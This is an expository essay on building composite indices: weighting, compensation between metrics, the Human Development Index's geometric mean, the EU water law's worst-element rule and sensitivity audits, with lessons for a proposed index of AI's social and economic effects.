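The Resource Governance Index rates 58 countries on how openly they manage oil, gas and mining. Its designers wanted reporting practices to count twice as much as any other component, but reporting had only slightly more influence than safeguards. The four components are correlated (0.41 to 0.82), so changing the weights has little effect. To produce the intended influence, Becker and colleagues would have had to give reporting a weight of 1.30 and safeguards a weight of −0.46, which would reward countries for worse safeguards. When they allowed only positive weights, nearly all the weight went to reporting, and South Africa dropped 31 places.

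The Good Country Index, which rates 125 countries on what they contribute to the rest of the world, had the opposite problem. Its peace component was negatively correlated with the other six, so a country's peace score tended to offset its other scores. Becker and colleagues regard this as a fault in the concept of an index. They cite a review of another index, which concluded that negatively correlated metrics should be shown on a scoreboard rather than averaged. An AI index could easily have the same problem. If AI raised output most in the countries where it also reduced young people's employment most, an average of the two metrics might hardly differ between countries, even though both effects were large.

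The Water Retention Index, which covers European river basins, was easier to fix. Its components were only weakly correlated, and moderate changes to the weights gave them all equal influence.

A component with low influence can still matter to some countries. The Good Country Index averages each country's ranks on its seven components, so if a country fell 70 places on peace, its average rank would still worsen by ten. A component's influence also depends on which countries are in the data, and could change if others were added. Designers should therefore publish each component's influence beside its weight, but they needn't adjust the weights to match. *Intersections of climate and society*, a study of vulnerability to cold in Northern Norway, keeps equal weights because they are transparent and allow comparison with earlier work, but acknowledges that its indicators contribute unequally.

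Even equal weights can favour one subject. *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe's Sustainable Development Goal performance* weights 166 indicators equally, but 57 of them concern the environment, which therefore gets 34% of the weight. In Karr's index, five of the twelve metrics count species, so they supply up to 25 of the 60 points. Losing one darter species can lower two of these metrics, the number of darter species and the total number of species.

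Data on work are much easier to find than data on institutions. If an AI index had eight metrics on work, three on information and one on institutions, and averaged all its metrics equally, work would get two-thirds of the weight only because more data were available. Designers could instead average the metrics within each area first and then average the three areas. But the single metric on institutions would then make up a third of the index, so any errors in it would affect the index more.

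### Two streams that score 44

Even with reasonable scores and weights, an average can hide which metrics are low. These are the grades behind the two totals of 44 in Karr's table, for Wertz Woods in Indiana and Station 220 on the Fox River in Illinois:

| Metric | Wertz Woods | Station 220 |
|---|---|---|
| Fish species | 5 | 3 |
| Individual fish | 5 | 5 |
| Darter species | 3 | 3 |
| Sunfish species | 1 | 1 |
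| Sucker species | 3 | 5 |
| Intolerant species | 1 | 5 |
| Omnivores | 5 | 3 |
| Insect-eating minnows | 5 | 3 |
| Green sunfish | 5 | 3 |
| Top carnivores | 1 | 3 |
| Hybrids | 5 | 5 |
| Diseased or damaged fish | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **44** | **44** |
| Arithmetic mean | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| Geometric mean | 3.07 | 3.39 |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 |

Wertz Woods had no intolerant species, no top carnivores and none of the sunfish that the metric counts. Even its middle grades are generous, because its only darter was the johnny darter and its only sucker the white sucker, and Karr ranked each as the most tolerant of its family. Station 220 got the lowest grade only for sunfish and had two intolerant species, but it fell somewhat short of expectations on six metrics. A biologist at Wertz Woods might look for whatever had removed the sensitive fish and the predators, while Station 220 seems to have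 milder problems across the whole community.

A total of 44 can include from zero to four lowest grades. This pair is not unusual. Karr's table has only ten sites with fish, and two others, Station 6 and a site on the DuPage River, also have the same total, 32.

The arithmetic mean is the total divided by twelve, so it can't separate the sites either. It allows full compensation, meaning that a gain of two points on any metric cancels a loss of two points on any other. The geometric mean multiplies the twelve scores and takes the twelfth root:

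Wertz Woods: (5⁷ × 3² × 1³)^(1/12) = 3.07

Station 220: (5⁵ × 3⁶ × 1¹)^(1/12) = 3.39

Wertz Woods scores lower because a drop from 3 to 1 divides the product by 3, while a rise from 3 to 5 multiplies it by only 1.67. High grades therefore only partly make up for low ones.

Taking the minimum, as European water law does in its worst-element rule, prevents high grades from compensating for low ones. But the minimum is 1 at both sites, because it doesn't depend on how many metrics have the lowest grade.

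The geometric mean's advantage here depends on Karr's arbitrary point values. If the lowest grade were worth 0 instead of 1, as in Ohio's invertebrate index, both products would be zero and the geometric mean would tell the sites apart no better than the minimum does. Subtracting a point from every grade would not change a comparison of arithmetic means.

### Suter's charge and the reply

Suter's critique of ecosystem health argued that one metric can eclipse an effect on another. Suter also objected that a score has no clear meaning if it can result either from one low metric or from several moderate ones. Vadas and colleagues list these among six objections and answer each. They reply that an index averages its metrics, so a single low one might reduce the score slightly but is unlikely to turn a good score into a poor one. Several moderate metrics will produce a moderate score, as the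 designers intended.

Suter worried that an index would miss real damage, but this reply shows only that an index won't overreact to one bad result. That helps when the bad result comes from an unlucky catch. When the damage is real, the total falls only slightly, which is what Suter meant by eclipsing. Several moderate metrics do produce a moderate score, but Wertz Woods also got a moderate score with seven metrics at the top grade and three at the lowest.

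Suppose a stream with a perfect score of 60 loses all its intolerant species and all its top carnivores, and no other grade changes. Each loss takes four points off the total, leaving 52, which is still "Good". Yet Karr's own description lists "few top carnivores" as a sign of a poor stream. Vadas and colleagues point out that a fine stream taken over by invasive trout would rate lower than one with only native fish, but the drop may be too small for anyone to act on.

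One of their stronger arguments is that particular metrics help identify causes. Deformities and tumours suggest toxic chemicals or disease, missing migratory fish suggest a dam or other barrier, and insects that shred fallen leaves reflect the state of the vegetation on the banks. But a manager can see these clues only in the separate metrics, so the argument supports publishing the metrics, not relying on the total.

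Totals also work well when damage is general. Karr and Chu (1997), in *Biological Monitoring*, describe an index with a maximum of 45. Streams in nearly pristine parts of Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming scored 44, and those in areas with light recreation scored 41. Heavy recreation went with a score of 28, and streams in the nearby town of Jackson scored 21. Urban streams in Seattle scored 9. Masking is more serious for narrow damage that affects one or two metrics and leaves the others alone. (Karr and Chu attribute objections like Suter's to the bad reputation that diversity indices had left behind. That may explain some of the hostility, but it doesn't answer the charge.)

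The defence is weaker for AI than for rivers. Ecologists choose metrics that respond to human disturbance, so the metrics tend to get worse together. AI's effects may well go in opposite directions, with output rising while firms hire fewer beginners. Vadas and colleagues compare a multimetric index to a diversified investment portfolio, which protects an investor from the swings of any one asset. But an investor can sell the shares that rose to cover losses on the others, whereas higher productivity at other firms doesn't compensate a 23-year-old who can't find a first job.

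### Losses hidden inside a single metric

Masking can also happen before anyone combines the metrics, because many metrics are averages over people or places. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the workforce and its employment falls by 20%. Total employment falls by only 0.05 × 20%, or 1%. If employment in the rest of the workforce grows by 1.1%, the total doesn't fall. Something similar happened in the US payroll data.

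If total employment is one of ten equally weighted metrics and the scores change in proportion, the 1% fall reduces the index by about 0.1%. Averaging the ten metrics differently won't reveal what happened to the group, because total employment already combines the group with everyone else.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) corrects for part of this problem in a second version of the Human Development Index. This version reduces a country's scores for health, education and income according to how unequally people share in each:

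A = 1 − g ÷ m

adjusted score = (1 − A) × score

Here m is the arithmetic mean across people and g is the geometric mean. If two people have incomes of $2,000 and $8,000, m is $5,000 and g is $4,000, so A is 0.2. If both have $5,000, A is 0. In Nepal, UNDP calculates A as 0.150 for life expectancy, 0.398 for schooling and 0.319 for income. The adjustment lowers the country's overall score from 0.622 to 0.437, a loss of 29.7%.

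The correction is large for Nepal because the inequality is large and affects many people. It would be very small for the invented workforce. If employment is at 80% of its former level for 5% of the workforce and at 100% for everyone else, the arithmetic mean is 99.0% and the geometric mean is 98.9%, so A is about 0.001. An index meant to detect harm to a small group needs a separate metric for that group.

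UNDP notes that the adjusted index also doesn't capture overlapping inequalities. A country gets the same score whether its poorest people are also the sickest and least educated or different people have each of these disadvantages. Detecting the overlap would require all the data on each person to come from a single survey. For AI, that would mean asking the same people about their jobs, their news and their dealings with public offices.

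### The Human Development Index and the geometric mean

The best-documented dispute over compensation concerns the main Human Development Index. Until 2010 it was the arithmetic mean of a country's three scores. The 2010 report replaced this with the geometric mean:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), who both worked in the UN office that produces the index, explain the change to a geometric mean in *Measuring Wellbeing*. Under the old formula, a high score in one dimension could fully compensate for a low one in another, however low it was. They thought some compensation was realistic, since education can, for example, help a person with a disability to communicate. But schooling is of little use to someone who is starving. The geometric mean is a compromise between full compensation and none.

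A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 in the three dimensions has an arithmetic mean of 0.70, which UNDP would now class as high human development. Its geometric mean is 0.62, which is medium. A country with 0.7 in every dimension scores 0.70 under both formulas.

For many real countries the difference is smaller. UNDP's worked example for 2023 is Benin, which scores 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. The geometric mean is 0.515, and the arithmetic mean would be 0.525. But the education score is itself an arithmetic mean of 0.578 for children's expected schooling and 0.213 for adults' past schooling. If UNDP used a geometric mean there too, Benin's education score would drop to 0.351 and its overall score to 0.495. The little-noticed choice of mean within education therefore changes Benin's overall score about twice as much as the disputed choice of mean across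 the three scores. UNDP defends full compensation within education by arguing that many developing countries have poorly schooled adults but are eager to get all their children into school.

Another advantage of the geometric mean, according to Klugman and Kovacevic, is that countries keep the same ranking if designers multiply one component by a constant, for instance by changing its units. The ranking can still change if designers move a floor. If any dimension is at its floor, the whole index is zero. Klugman and Kovacevic therefore interpret the floors as subsistence levels, below which a society could not be expected to survive.

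### The price of a year of life

Martin Ravallion, then head of research at the World Bank, objected to how the new formula traded income against life expectancy. An index that includes both implies an amount of extra income that makes up for losing a year of life. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion 2011) puts that amount at $0.51 per person per year for Zimbabwe, $5.51 for Liberia and about $9,000 for the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's annual income by $0.52 per person and shortened life expectancy by a year would therefore raise the country's score.

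The reason is the income floor. For a small change, the geometric mean implies that

value of a year = income × ln(income ÷ income floor) ÷ (life expectancy − 20)

As income approaches the floor, the logarithm approaches zero, and so does the value of a year. With the arithmetic mean and the same floors and ceilings, the value is about 10% of income everywhere. The effect on two invented countries, using the 2010 income floor of $163, is as follows:

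| | Income $200, life expectancy 50 | Income $40,000, life expectancy 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | $20.56 | $4,113 |
| Geometric mean | $1.36 | $3,669 |

UNDP adopted the geometric mean to make it harder for a gain in one dimension to compensate for a low score in another. But in one poor country, an income gain of $1.36 now compensates for the loss of a year of life, where it used to take $20.56. The formula gives the most weight to the dimension closest to its minimum. In very poor countries that dimension is income, so a very small gain in income can hide a loss of health. Ravallion found that the change lowered the implied value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries.

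Francisco Rodríguez, head of research at the UN office, defended the new formula in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010). His main argument was that the index measures people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, and not the value of their lives. He argued that the large differences between countries show only that extra income adds little to capabilities where people are already rich. Two other critics had said the new formula made sub-Saharan Africa look worse, but Rodríguez played down the effect. The region's score was 62.3% of the world figure, compared with 64.1% under the old formula.

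Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, agreed that it had been a flaw to let a high score on one component fully compensate for a low score on another. But he argued that the amount of compensation depends on the rates at which the index trades one component for another, so Rodríguez could not criticise the old rates and also call the new ones irrelevant. Ravallion added that the new formula considerably lowered the scores of many individual African countries, which a regional average can obscure.

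Ravallion's argument is stronger, because a government that wants to raise its score faces the index's exchange rate between income and years of life, whatever the index is supposed to mean. This holds even though Rodríguez is right that the index need not reflect what anyone would pay for a longer life. The most extreme figures do come from countries with incomes very close to the floor, which UNDP chooses and now sets at $100. In the invented poor country, lowering the floor from $163 to $100 would by itself raise the value of a year of life from $1.36 to $4.62.

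The problem also affects schooling. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found that the new formula valued extra schooling at many times its economic return. Ravallion preferred the economist Chakravarty's formula, which also limits compensation. According to *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, Chakravarty's formula has more sensible exchange rates, but the Human Development Index produces more sensible rankings. The paper traces each fault to a particular assumption and shows how to build an index with neither fault.

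Before they publish an AI index, its designers could calculate how much of a gain in one metric offsets a loss in another. Suppose they give equal weight to productivity growth, scored from 0 at no growth to 1 at 4% a year, and to young people's employment in exposed occupations, scored from 0 at 50% of its expected level to 1 at 100%. With an arithmetic mean, a ten-point fall in young people's employment lowers that metric's score by 0.2, and an extra 0.8 percentage points of productivity growth cancels it. If the designers would not defend that trade-off in public, they should change the scales or the weights, or report the two metrics separately.

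## Letting the worst element decide

Designers who don't want a gain on one measure to offset a loss on another can let the lowest score decide the result. The EU's Water Framework Directive does this for rivers, lakes and coastal waters, under a rule called "one out, all out".

### How the rule works

The directive has five classes of ecological status: high, good, moderate, poor and bad. Biologists rate each biological element of a river separately, such as its fish, invertebrates, and plants and algae. Supporting elements such as nutrients and oxygen are also rated, but on their own they can lower a river only as far as moderate. The river then takes the lowest of these classes. For example, if the invertebrates are rated high, the plants and nutrients good, and the fish moderate, the river is rated moderate until the fish improve.

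Chemical status is separate and has only two classes. A river fails if a single listed pollutant exceeds its limit. Member states originally had 15 years to bring their waters to good ecological and chemical status, with extensions and exemptions. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/805* (2026), which amends the original law, reports in its preamble that 40% of surface water bodies had good or high ecological status in 2021 and 38% had good chemical status.

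The rule applies only between elements. Within the fish element, many countries average several metrics in a multimetric index, so masking can still happen. A river that has lost one sensitive species may still be classed as good on the fish element.

The usual defence of the rule is precautionary. EU treaties base environmental policy on the precautionary principle, which roughly means that authorities should act against a serious threat before the evidence for it is complete. If fish are disappearing from a river while its insects thrive, the cause might be a weir that blocks fish migration and will never harm the insects, or a new pollutant that hasn't harmed them yet. The river fails under the rule in both cases, and nobody has to decide how far healthy insects make up for missing fish.

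### False alarms and missed damage

The cost of this caution is that every extra element is another chance to fail a healthy river by mistake. If each element that is truly good has a probability e of failing through bad luck in sampling or measurement, and the errors are independent, then with n elements

chance of wrongly failing the river = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If each element has an error rate of 10%, a healthy river fails 34% of the time when biologists assess four elements and 57% of the time when they assess eight. To keep the overall rate at 10%, they would have to reduce the error rate for each element to 2.6% with four elements or 1.3% with eight.

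The errors may not be independent. A flood just before the survey could lower the results for fish, insects and plants together, and errors that occur together produce fewer false failures. If they always occurred together, the river would wrongly fail only 10% of the time, however many elements it had.

Designers could make the rule more lenient, but they would miss more real damage. Suppose a truly failing element also has a 10% chance of passing by mistake. The table compares the worst-element rule with two alternatives, for a healthy river and one where only the fish element is failing.

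| A river fails if | Healthy river fails (4 elements) | Healthy river fails (8 elements) | River with damaged fish fails (4 elements) | River with damaged fish fails (8 elements) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any element fails | 34% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Any two elements fail | 5% | 19% | 25% | 48% |
| The same element fails in two surveys running | 4% | 8% | 82% | 82% |

Requiring two failed elements gets rid of most false alarms, but with four elements it misses three-quarters of the rivers where only the fish are damaged. Repeating the survey works much better in this example, but it causes a delay and only helps with errors that change from one survey to the next. If biologists set the expected number of fish species at a site too high, the fish would wrongly fail both times.

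### Comparing countries and tracking progress

*Comparison of ecological status between countries and river basin management plans* (Lyche Solheim, Austnes and colleagues, 2020) analysed the results that countries report to the EU for their rivers and lakes, and found major problems in comparing them. The way a country combines its results could be enough to cause such a problem, because a country that averaged the scores for its elements instead of taking the lowest could report more good rivers than a neighbour with rivers in the same condition.

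Even countries that follow the rule exactly are hard to compare, because those that measure fewer elements may look better. Suppose that each element is good in 80% of rivers, independently of the others. A country that assesses only invertebrates would report 80% of its rivers as good. A neighbour with identical rivers that assesses four elements would report 41%. The more thorough country looks half as successful, which is a poor reward for monitoring. (An element of unknown status raises a related problem, since the rule can't use a result that nobody has.)

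Critics also say that the rule hides progress. If a river's fish, insects, plants and nutrients are all rated moderate and a new sewage works raises three of them to good, the river's overall rating is still moderate.

This can happen to one river, but its effect on the European totals is harder to judge. If about as many elements got worse as improved, the rule would hide many changes but little net progress. The European Parliament and Council mention some improvement in certain biological elements but give no figures. Measuring net progress would take comparable data from successive rounds of river basin plans, because a change of method between rounds can look like a change in the river.

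Chemical status is a better example for the critics. According to the European Parliament and Council, old and widespread contamination by mercury and similar persistent substances masks some positive trends. Mercury can remain in a river for decades after its source is gone. A government could remove several other pollutants in that time and still report a failure every year. So the worst-element rule masks information too, because one low value hides improvements elsewhere.

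### The ban on deterioration

A low rating for one element can hide losses in others too. Once a river's fish are rated poor, its insects could fall from high to poor without changing the river's overall status. A developer might prefer to build on a river that has already failed, since the official result couldn't get much worse.

A separate part of the directive deals with this by requiring member states to prevent deterioration. In a 2015 case about plans to deepen the River Weser in Germany, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a fall of one class in a single element counts as deterioration, even if the river's overall status stays the same. If an element is already in the lowest class, any further decline counts. The European Parliament and Council have now written this definition into the law.

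Here is how the two rules would treat an invented river before and after the construction of a small dam:

| Element | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | Moderate | Moderate |
| Invertebrates | High | Moderate |
| Plants and algae | Good | Good |
| Nutrients | Good | Good |
| **Overall status** | **Moderate** | **Moderate** |
| **Deterioration** | | **Yes, in invertebrates** |

The ban covers much of what the worst-element rule misses, and it doesn't require anyone to weigh insects against fish. But classes are broad, so an element can slide from the top of good to the bottom of good without breaching the ban. Measurement error is a problem here too, because it can make a river appear to breach the ban when nothing has changed. If each of eight unchanged elements had a 5% chance of appearing to drop a class, at least one would appear to do so in 34% of rivers.

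The ban also has more immediate consequences than the status rule, because it can stop a particular project. The European Parliament and Council say that the court's judgments, stricter limits and a longer list of pollutants have made the ban harder to apply, so they added two exemptions.

The first exemption allows temporary harm from a new or modified project if the effect is no longer detectable after one year, or after three years for biological elements. An authority must predict the recovery beforehand and check it afterwards, and the harm may not come from a direct discharge of pollutants. The second exemption allows people to move polluted water or sediment, for example when they dredge a channel, if this doesn't increase the total load of pollutants. The receiving water must already fail for most of the substances involved, and its ecological status must not be expected to fall a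 class.

The European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a network of environmental groups, opposed both exemptions. EEB's *EU Council adopts improved water quality standards* calls them the result of a hijacked update and says the law now allows pollution to be moved between water bodies. The second claim fairly describes the exemption for moving sediment, though it leaves out the conditions. In index terms, this exemption brings back limited compensation, because a cleaner river in one place can now offset a dirtier one elsewhere. The exemption for temporary harm is easier to defend if authorities do go back and check. But its conditions apply to one project at a time, so a series of projects might keep a river's insect numbers low for much longer than three years.

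### The settlement of 2026

The new directive settled the dispute about hidden progress by keeping the rule and adding to it. The Parliament approved the text without amendment on 26 March 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Adoption of legislative acts following the European Parliament's second reading* (2026). The directive entered into force on 10 May 2026, and member states have until 21 December 2027 to put it into national law, according to the European Parliament's *Protection of groundwater against pollution and environmental quality standards*.

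The preamble to the final text says that assessment rests on the one-out-all-out principle and that "it should remain so". It also calls for EU-wide harmonised indicators of progress that present each element separately. These are meant to show whether an element has improved or declined even when the river as a whole still fails, and to let readers compare countries. They don't change the official result, so a river with three improved elements and one failing element will still fail, but its government will have a standard way to report the improvements.

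This arrangement is sensible because readers can use the single status to check whether every element has reached the required standard, and the separate indicators to see whether anything is changing. But the European Parliament and Council only gave the European Commission the power to adopt the indicators, and the article granting that power sets no deadline. Until the Commission adopts them, most of the improvement will not take effect. Member states must at least publish their biological monitoring data every three years and their chemical data every two, though official status will still appear only every six years.

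The new directive also moves pollutants that matter only in certain river basins from ecological status to chemical status. A river rated moderate only because of one such pollutant could therefore rise to good ecological status without any change in the water, while its chemical status might switch to a fail. Analysts who want a continuous series will have to recalculate the earlier years.

The settlement may not last long. In December 2025 the Commission promised to "review and revise" the Water Framework Directive by the middle of 2026, according to the passage quoted in EEB's *Complaint to the European Ombudsman* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for evidence on targeted revision* (2026) reported that the Commission began collecting evidence on 17 March, nine days before the Parliament approved the previous changes. The revision is meant to remove obstacles to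 recycling and to the supply of critical raw materials.

Reuters' *EU faces complaint over plan to simplify more environmental laws* (2026) reports that mining and metals companies say the directive delays permits for new mines. In September five environmental groups complained to the European Ombudsman, an independent watchdog without enforcement powers, that the Commission had announced the revision without enough evidence or consultation. Wetlands International Europe's *Our complaint to the Ombudswoman* (2026) points out that an extensive official review had found the directive fit for purpose a few years earlier. That review, completed in 2019, attributed the slow progress partly to slow implementation and a lack of money. Since the companies object to permit delays, the ban on deterioration seems a more likely target of the revision than the worst-element rule.

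### The argument in England

England kept the rule in its own regulations after the UK left the EU, and the 2026 directive doesn't apply there. In 2025 the Independent Water Commission, chaired by Jon Cunliffe, published a review of the whole water sector. Its *Summary Report* makes 88 recommendations and asks for a vision that is "ambitious but achievable".

In *A river without fish is not a healthy river*, Gray (2025), head of science and policy at the campaign group WildFish, objected to the review's proposal to weaken the worst-element rule. In 2022, only 14% of England's rivers had good ecological status, although they passed 77% of the individual tests. Poor fish populations accounted for 57% of the failures. Gray argued that relaxing the rule would create an illusion of progress, and that the real problem is that regulators don't enforce the law.

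The rule would produce the gap between 14% and 77% even if the data had no mistakes. If each river had seven or eight independent tests, with a 77% chance of passing each one, 12% to 16% of rivers would pass them all.

Gray also warns that more than three-quarters of rivers would pass without the rule, and that most of those would have unhealthy fish. This confuses the share of tests passed with the share of rivers that would pass, which would depend on what replaced the rule and could be well below 77%. The worry about fish remains, however. If 57% of the failing rivers failed because of fish, that is about 49% of all rivers. Any new rule that passed 77% of rivers would have to pass many of these, and they would make up between a third and two-thirds of the "good" rivers.

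Gray also argues that the rule catches several small pressures that combine to harm wildlife. That is true only if the combined harm shows up in one element, such as fish, which often respond to many pressures at once. If warm water, low flow and mild pollution each left a different element just inside the good class, the river would pass. An average of the underlying scores would be more likely to reveal this damage.

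The case for reform appears in a consultation that the UK's environment department, Defra, had commissioned a year earlier. For *Review ecological health of the water environment*, Dick, Mathews and Johnson (2024) collected questionnaires from 18 people at an online event. Half came from non-governmental bodies and 22% from water companies. Asked whether failure in one element should prevent a river from being classed as good, eight people disagreed (44%), seven agreed (39%) and three were unsure (17%). With so few respondents, these results are almost no guide to wider opinion.

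The comments and the other answers are more useful. Many respondents saw advantages in the rule but doubted how well it worked in practice, and their complaints about the whole system included patchy data and a lack of statistical rigour. Of the 15 who had tried to find out which element had caused a failure, 11 found it difficult. This is a serious defect, because the main practical benefit of a worst-element rule is that it directs people to the problem. The defect is in how the agencies publish their data, so changing the rule wouldn't fix it.

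Seventeen of the 18 wanted the system to report whether conditions were improving, stable or getting worse. Dick and colleagues also found that 89% would not back a scheme that abandoned biology and used only targets for certain chemicals and physical conditions.

The government has not committed to a particular change. Defra's *A new vision for water* (2026), a White Paper updated in February, promises a water bill and says that ministers are "exploring updates" to the regulations that contain the rule. It argues that the current legal framework may encourage people to focus on compliance instead of the best outcomes. It also promises to explore new long-term targets, and admits that England is still far from meeting its existing objectives 25 years after the original directive.

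Both sides have a point. Reformers want credit for partial progress, and campaigners want a river with failing fish to keep counting as a failure. England could meet both demands as the EU has tried to, by keeping the rule and publishing the trend in each element beside it. If the government removes the rule instead, it should recalculate the old results under the new method. Otherwise the share of rivers rated good would jump in a single year, and many people would mistake this for a recovery.

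### What would carry over to AI

The ban on deterioration would be easier to adapt to AI than the worst-element rule. It compares each metric with its own past, so it doesn't require an economy without AI as a reference or a common scale for jobs and news. An index could flag any metric that had fallen by more than its margin of error, regardless of the total score. In the American payroll data, such a flag would have appeared for workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI while total employment was still growing. The flag would not prove that AI caused the decline. Operators would also need to compare each metric with a fixed starting year, because slow losses could escape notice if they only compared it with the previous year.

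The worst-element rule depends on comparable scales, which AI metrics lack. "Good" means roughly the same thing for fish as for insects, because biologists judge both against rivers with little disturbance, and EU countries run a joint exercise to align their class boundaries. Nobody has aligned the scales for hiring rates and errors in AI answers, so the choice of scale determines which metric is worst. For example, young Americans' employment scored 0.62 with one floor and 0.24 with another. If the accuracy of AI answers scored 0.45, the designers could make either work or information the worst area by changing the employment floor.

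The metric with the lowest score may also be low for reasons unrelated to AI. The recent fall in Americans' trust in federal health information, for example, may have more to do with the change of president than with AI. That fall would slightly distort an average of ten metrics, but under a worst-element rule it could decide the whole score, and people would mistake a political shift for damage from AI.

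Noise would also distort the lowest score more than it distorts an average. Suppose that eight metrics all have a true score of 70 out of 100, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points. Their average would usually be close to 70, but the lowest would typically be about 56. If some metrics were noisier than others, they would tend to produce the lowest score, so a country's result could depend more on errors in its least reliable data than on its most serious problem.

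The rule would suit a short list of minimum conditions whose failure no gain elsewhere should excuse, even a doubling of productivity. One might be that a yearly audit of randomly chosen benefit claims finds fewer than a stated share wrongly refused. Another might be that an official with the power to overturn an automated refusal reviews every appeal. People can debate the thresholds in advance. The designers should fix the list before they see any results, so that nobody can pass by dropping the hardest condition. Where a measurement is noisy, they could require two failures in a row before counting the condition as failed.

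Most of the other candidate metrics aren't ready to decide a country's result on their own. Search visits to publishers, for instance, may fall because people have lost interest in the news rather than because of AI. A country shouldn't fail because of one metric when it's this unclear why that metric fell.

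## Testing an index for error, missing data and manipulation

Two teams can build indices from the same data but rank countries differently because they chose different metrics, scales, weights or combining rules. Designers can measure how much these choices matter by recalculating the index many times with different choices. But even an index with very stable results may measure the wrong thing or rely on incomplete or false data.

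### Varying the choices together

OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the organisation produced with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), recommends two kinds of analysis. Uncertainty analysis measures how much the results vary when designers vary their choices. Sensitivity analysis measures how much of that variation comes from each choice. The designers:

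1. list the options for each choice, such as three combining rules or several sets of weights
2. pick one option at random for every choice, and sometimes leave out a metric
3. calculate the index and record each country's rank
4. repeat this many times and report the range of ranks for each country
5. work out how much of the variation each choice explains

Choices interact, so changing them one at a time isn't enough. Suppose country A scores 0.9 for work, 0.5 for information and 0.4 for institutions, while country B scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.55.

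| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | A 0.60, B 0.58 | A 0.56, B 0.58 |
| Double weight for work | A 0.68, B 0.59 | A 0.63, B 0.59 |

Switching to the geometric mean puts B ahead when the weights are equal, but A leads under both means when work has double weight. Designers who compared the means using only the double weight would wrongly conclude that the choice of mean never affects the ranking.

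The handbook applies the method to the United Nations' 2001 Technology Achievement Index, which averages eight metrics, including patents, internet use and schooling. For 23 countries, the analysts varied the scoring scale, the combining rule, the method of setting weights and which of 20 experts' weights they used. They also left out one metric in most runs. On average, countries moved almost three places from their original ranks. South Korea's rank was one of the least stable. With equal weights, it came 5th under the arithmetic mean, 16th under the geometric mean and 9th under a rule that compares countries in pairs and counts the metrics on which each is ahead.

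To find out which choice mattered most, the analysts calculated

share explained by a choice = V(E(Y | X)) ÷ V(Y)

Here Y is the result, in this case the average change in rank, and X is the choice being tested. The analysts fix X at one option, average Y over all the other choices, and repeat this for each of X's remaining options. The variance of those averages, divided by the total variance of Y, is the share of the variance that X explains by itself. A second figure adds the variation X causes in combination with other choices.

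| Choice | By itself | Including interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Combining rule | 24.5% | 42.5% |
| Metric left out | 14.8% | 43.5% |
| Expert | 6.8% | 40.2% |
| Method of setting weights | 3.8% | 32.7% |
| Scoring scale | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The first column adds up to about 50%, so the other half of the variation came from interactions between the choices. (The second column exceeds 100% because each interaction counts towards every choice involved.) The OECD concluded that the index is not a robust measure of technological achievement if these options reflect real disagreement about how to build it.

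The scoring scale hardly mattered here, but the analysts tried only three ways of scaling the data. They didn't try changing the floor, which can more than double a score, as it does for young Americans' employment.

The analysts ran a second analysis that assumed everyone had agreed on the arithmetic mean. The ranks became much steadier, even with 72 countries. This agreement is useful if people have a reason for it, such as believing that the metrics can compensate for one another. But if designers fix the rule only to get steadier ranks, they hide the main disagreement.

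An AI index that tracks one country over time doesn't need ranks. Its designers could instead report the share of versions of the index in which the score fell between two years. A fall in 95% of versions would be much stronger evidence of decline than a fall in 60%.

### The audit of the Global Index on Responsible AI

In 2026 the Global Index on Responsible AI had what Adeleke and colleagues call an independent statistical pre-audit. They say it used an adapted version of a JRC auditing tool, but they don't name the auditor. The auditor is known for the Network Readiness Index, which the JRC itself audited in *Appendix III* (2026).

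The pre-audit combined seven scoring scales, three sets of weights and two combining rules into 42 versions of the index. Five more rankings used only the countries' relative positions. The top and bottom of the ranking were stable, and Norway came first throughout the published range. Many countries in the middle moved a lot. China ranked 42nd (published range 40th to 72nd) and South Africa ranked 77th (48th to 79th). In the versions with linear scoring scales, 65.2% of the 135 countries shifted by ten places or fewer, and about 47 shifted by more.

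The geometric mean changed the ranks more than any other choice, especially with equal weights. Many countries have scores of zero for some policies, which can reduce an ordinary geometric mean to zero. The auditors avoided this by adding 50 to each pillar score before combining the scores and subtracting 50 afterwards. For a country with 80 for AI policy, 0 for civil society and 40 for enabling conditions, the index's weights give:

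| Combining rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60 |
| Geometric mean after adding 50 | 56 |
| Ordinary geometric mean | 0 |

So even a softened penalty for uneven scores disrupted the ranking. Yet the published ranges leave out the geometric mean. They come from 15 versions with linear scales and arithmetic means, after dropping each country's highest and lowest rank. Adeleke and colleagues explain that this is easier to interpret and consistent with the method they chose. That is a fair reason to publish the narrower range, but readers can use it to judge how uncertain a rank is only if they accept that strong policies can make up for weak conditions. Readers who doubt this also need the wider range that includes the geometric mean.

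Leaving out a single metric made little difference. Omitting the most influential one, the share of electricity from low-carbon sources, moved countries by a combined 34 places, or an average of about a quarter of a place each. The Technology Achievement Index was more sensitive to omissions, probably because it has only eight metrics while this index has 38.

The audit seems to have changed little in the index. It found that the metric for fairness and non-discrimination was somewhat redundant, with a correlation of 0.93 with the score for its whole dimension. The team could have shifted some weight from it to environmental impact, but kept equal weights because they were simpler and easier to explain. Adeleke and colleagues conclude that they need better data on civil society before they can increase its weight in later editions.

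### Checking against the real world

The OECD accepts that robustness doesn't guarantee a sensible index. An index made up of a single irrelevant metric would do very well in these tests because it has no weights or combining rule to vary. Ecologists therefore also compare an index with evidence from outside it.

*Evaluation Guidelines for Ecological Indicators* (Jackson, Kurtz and Fisher, 2000) advises researchers to choose test sites that range from the best attainable condition to severe damage. Researchers must judge each site's condition without using the index they are testing, just as biologists should choose reference sites without considering the fish that live there.

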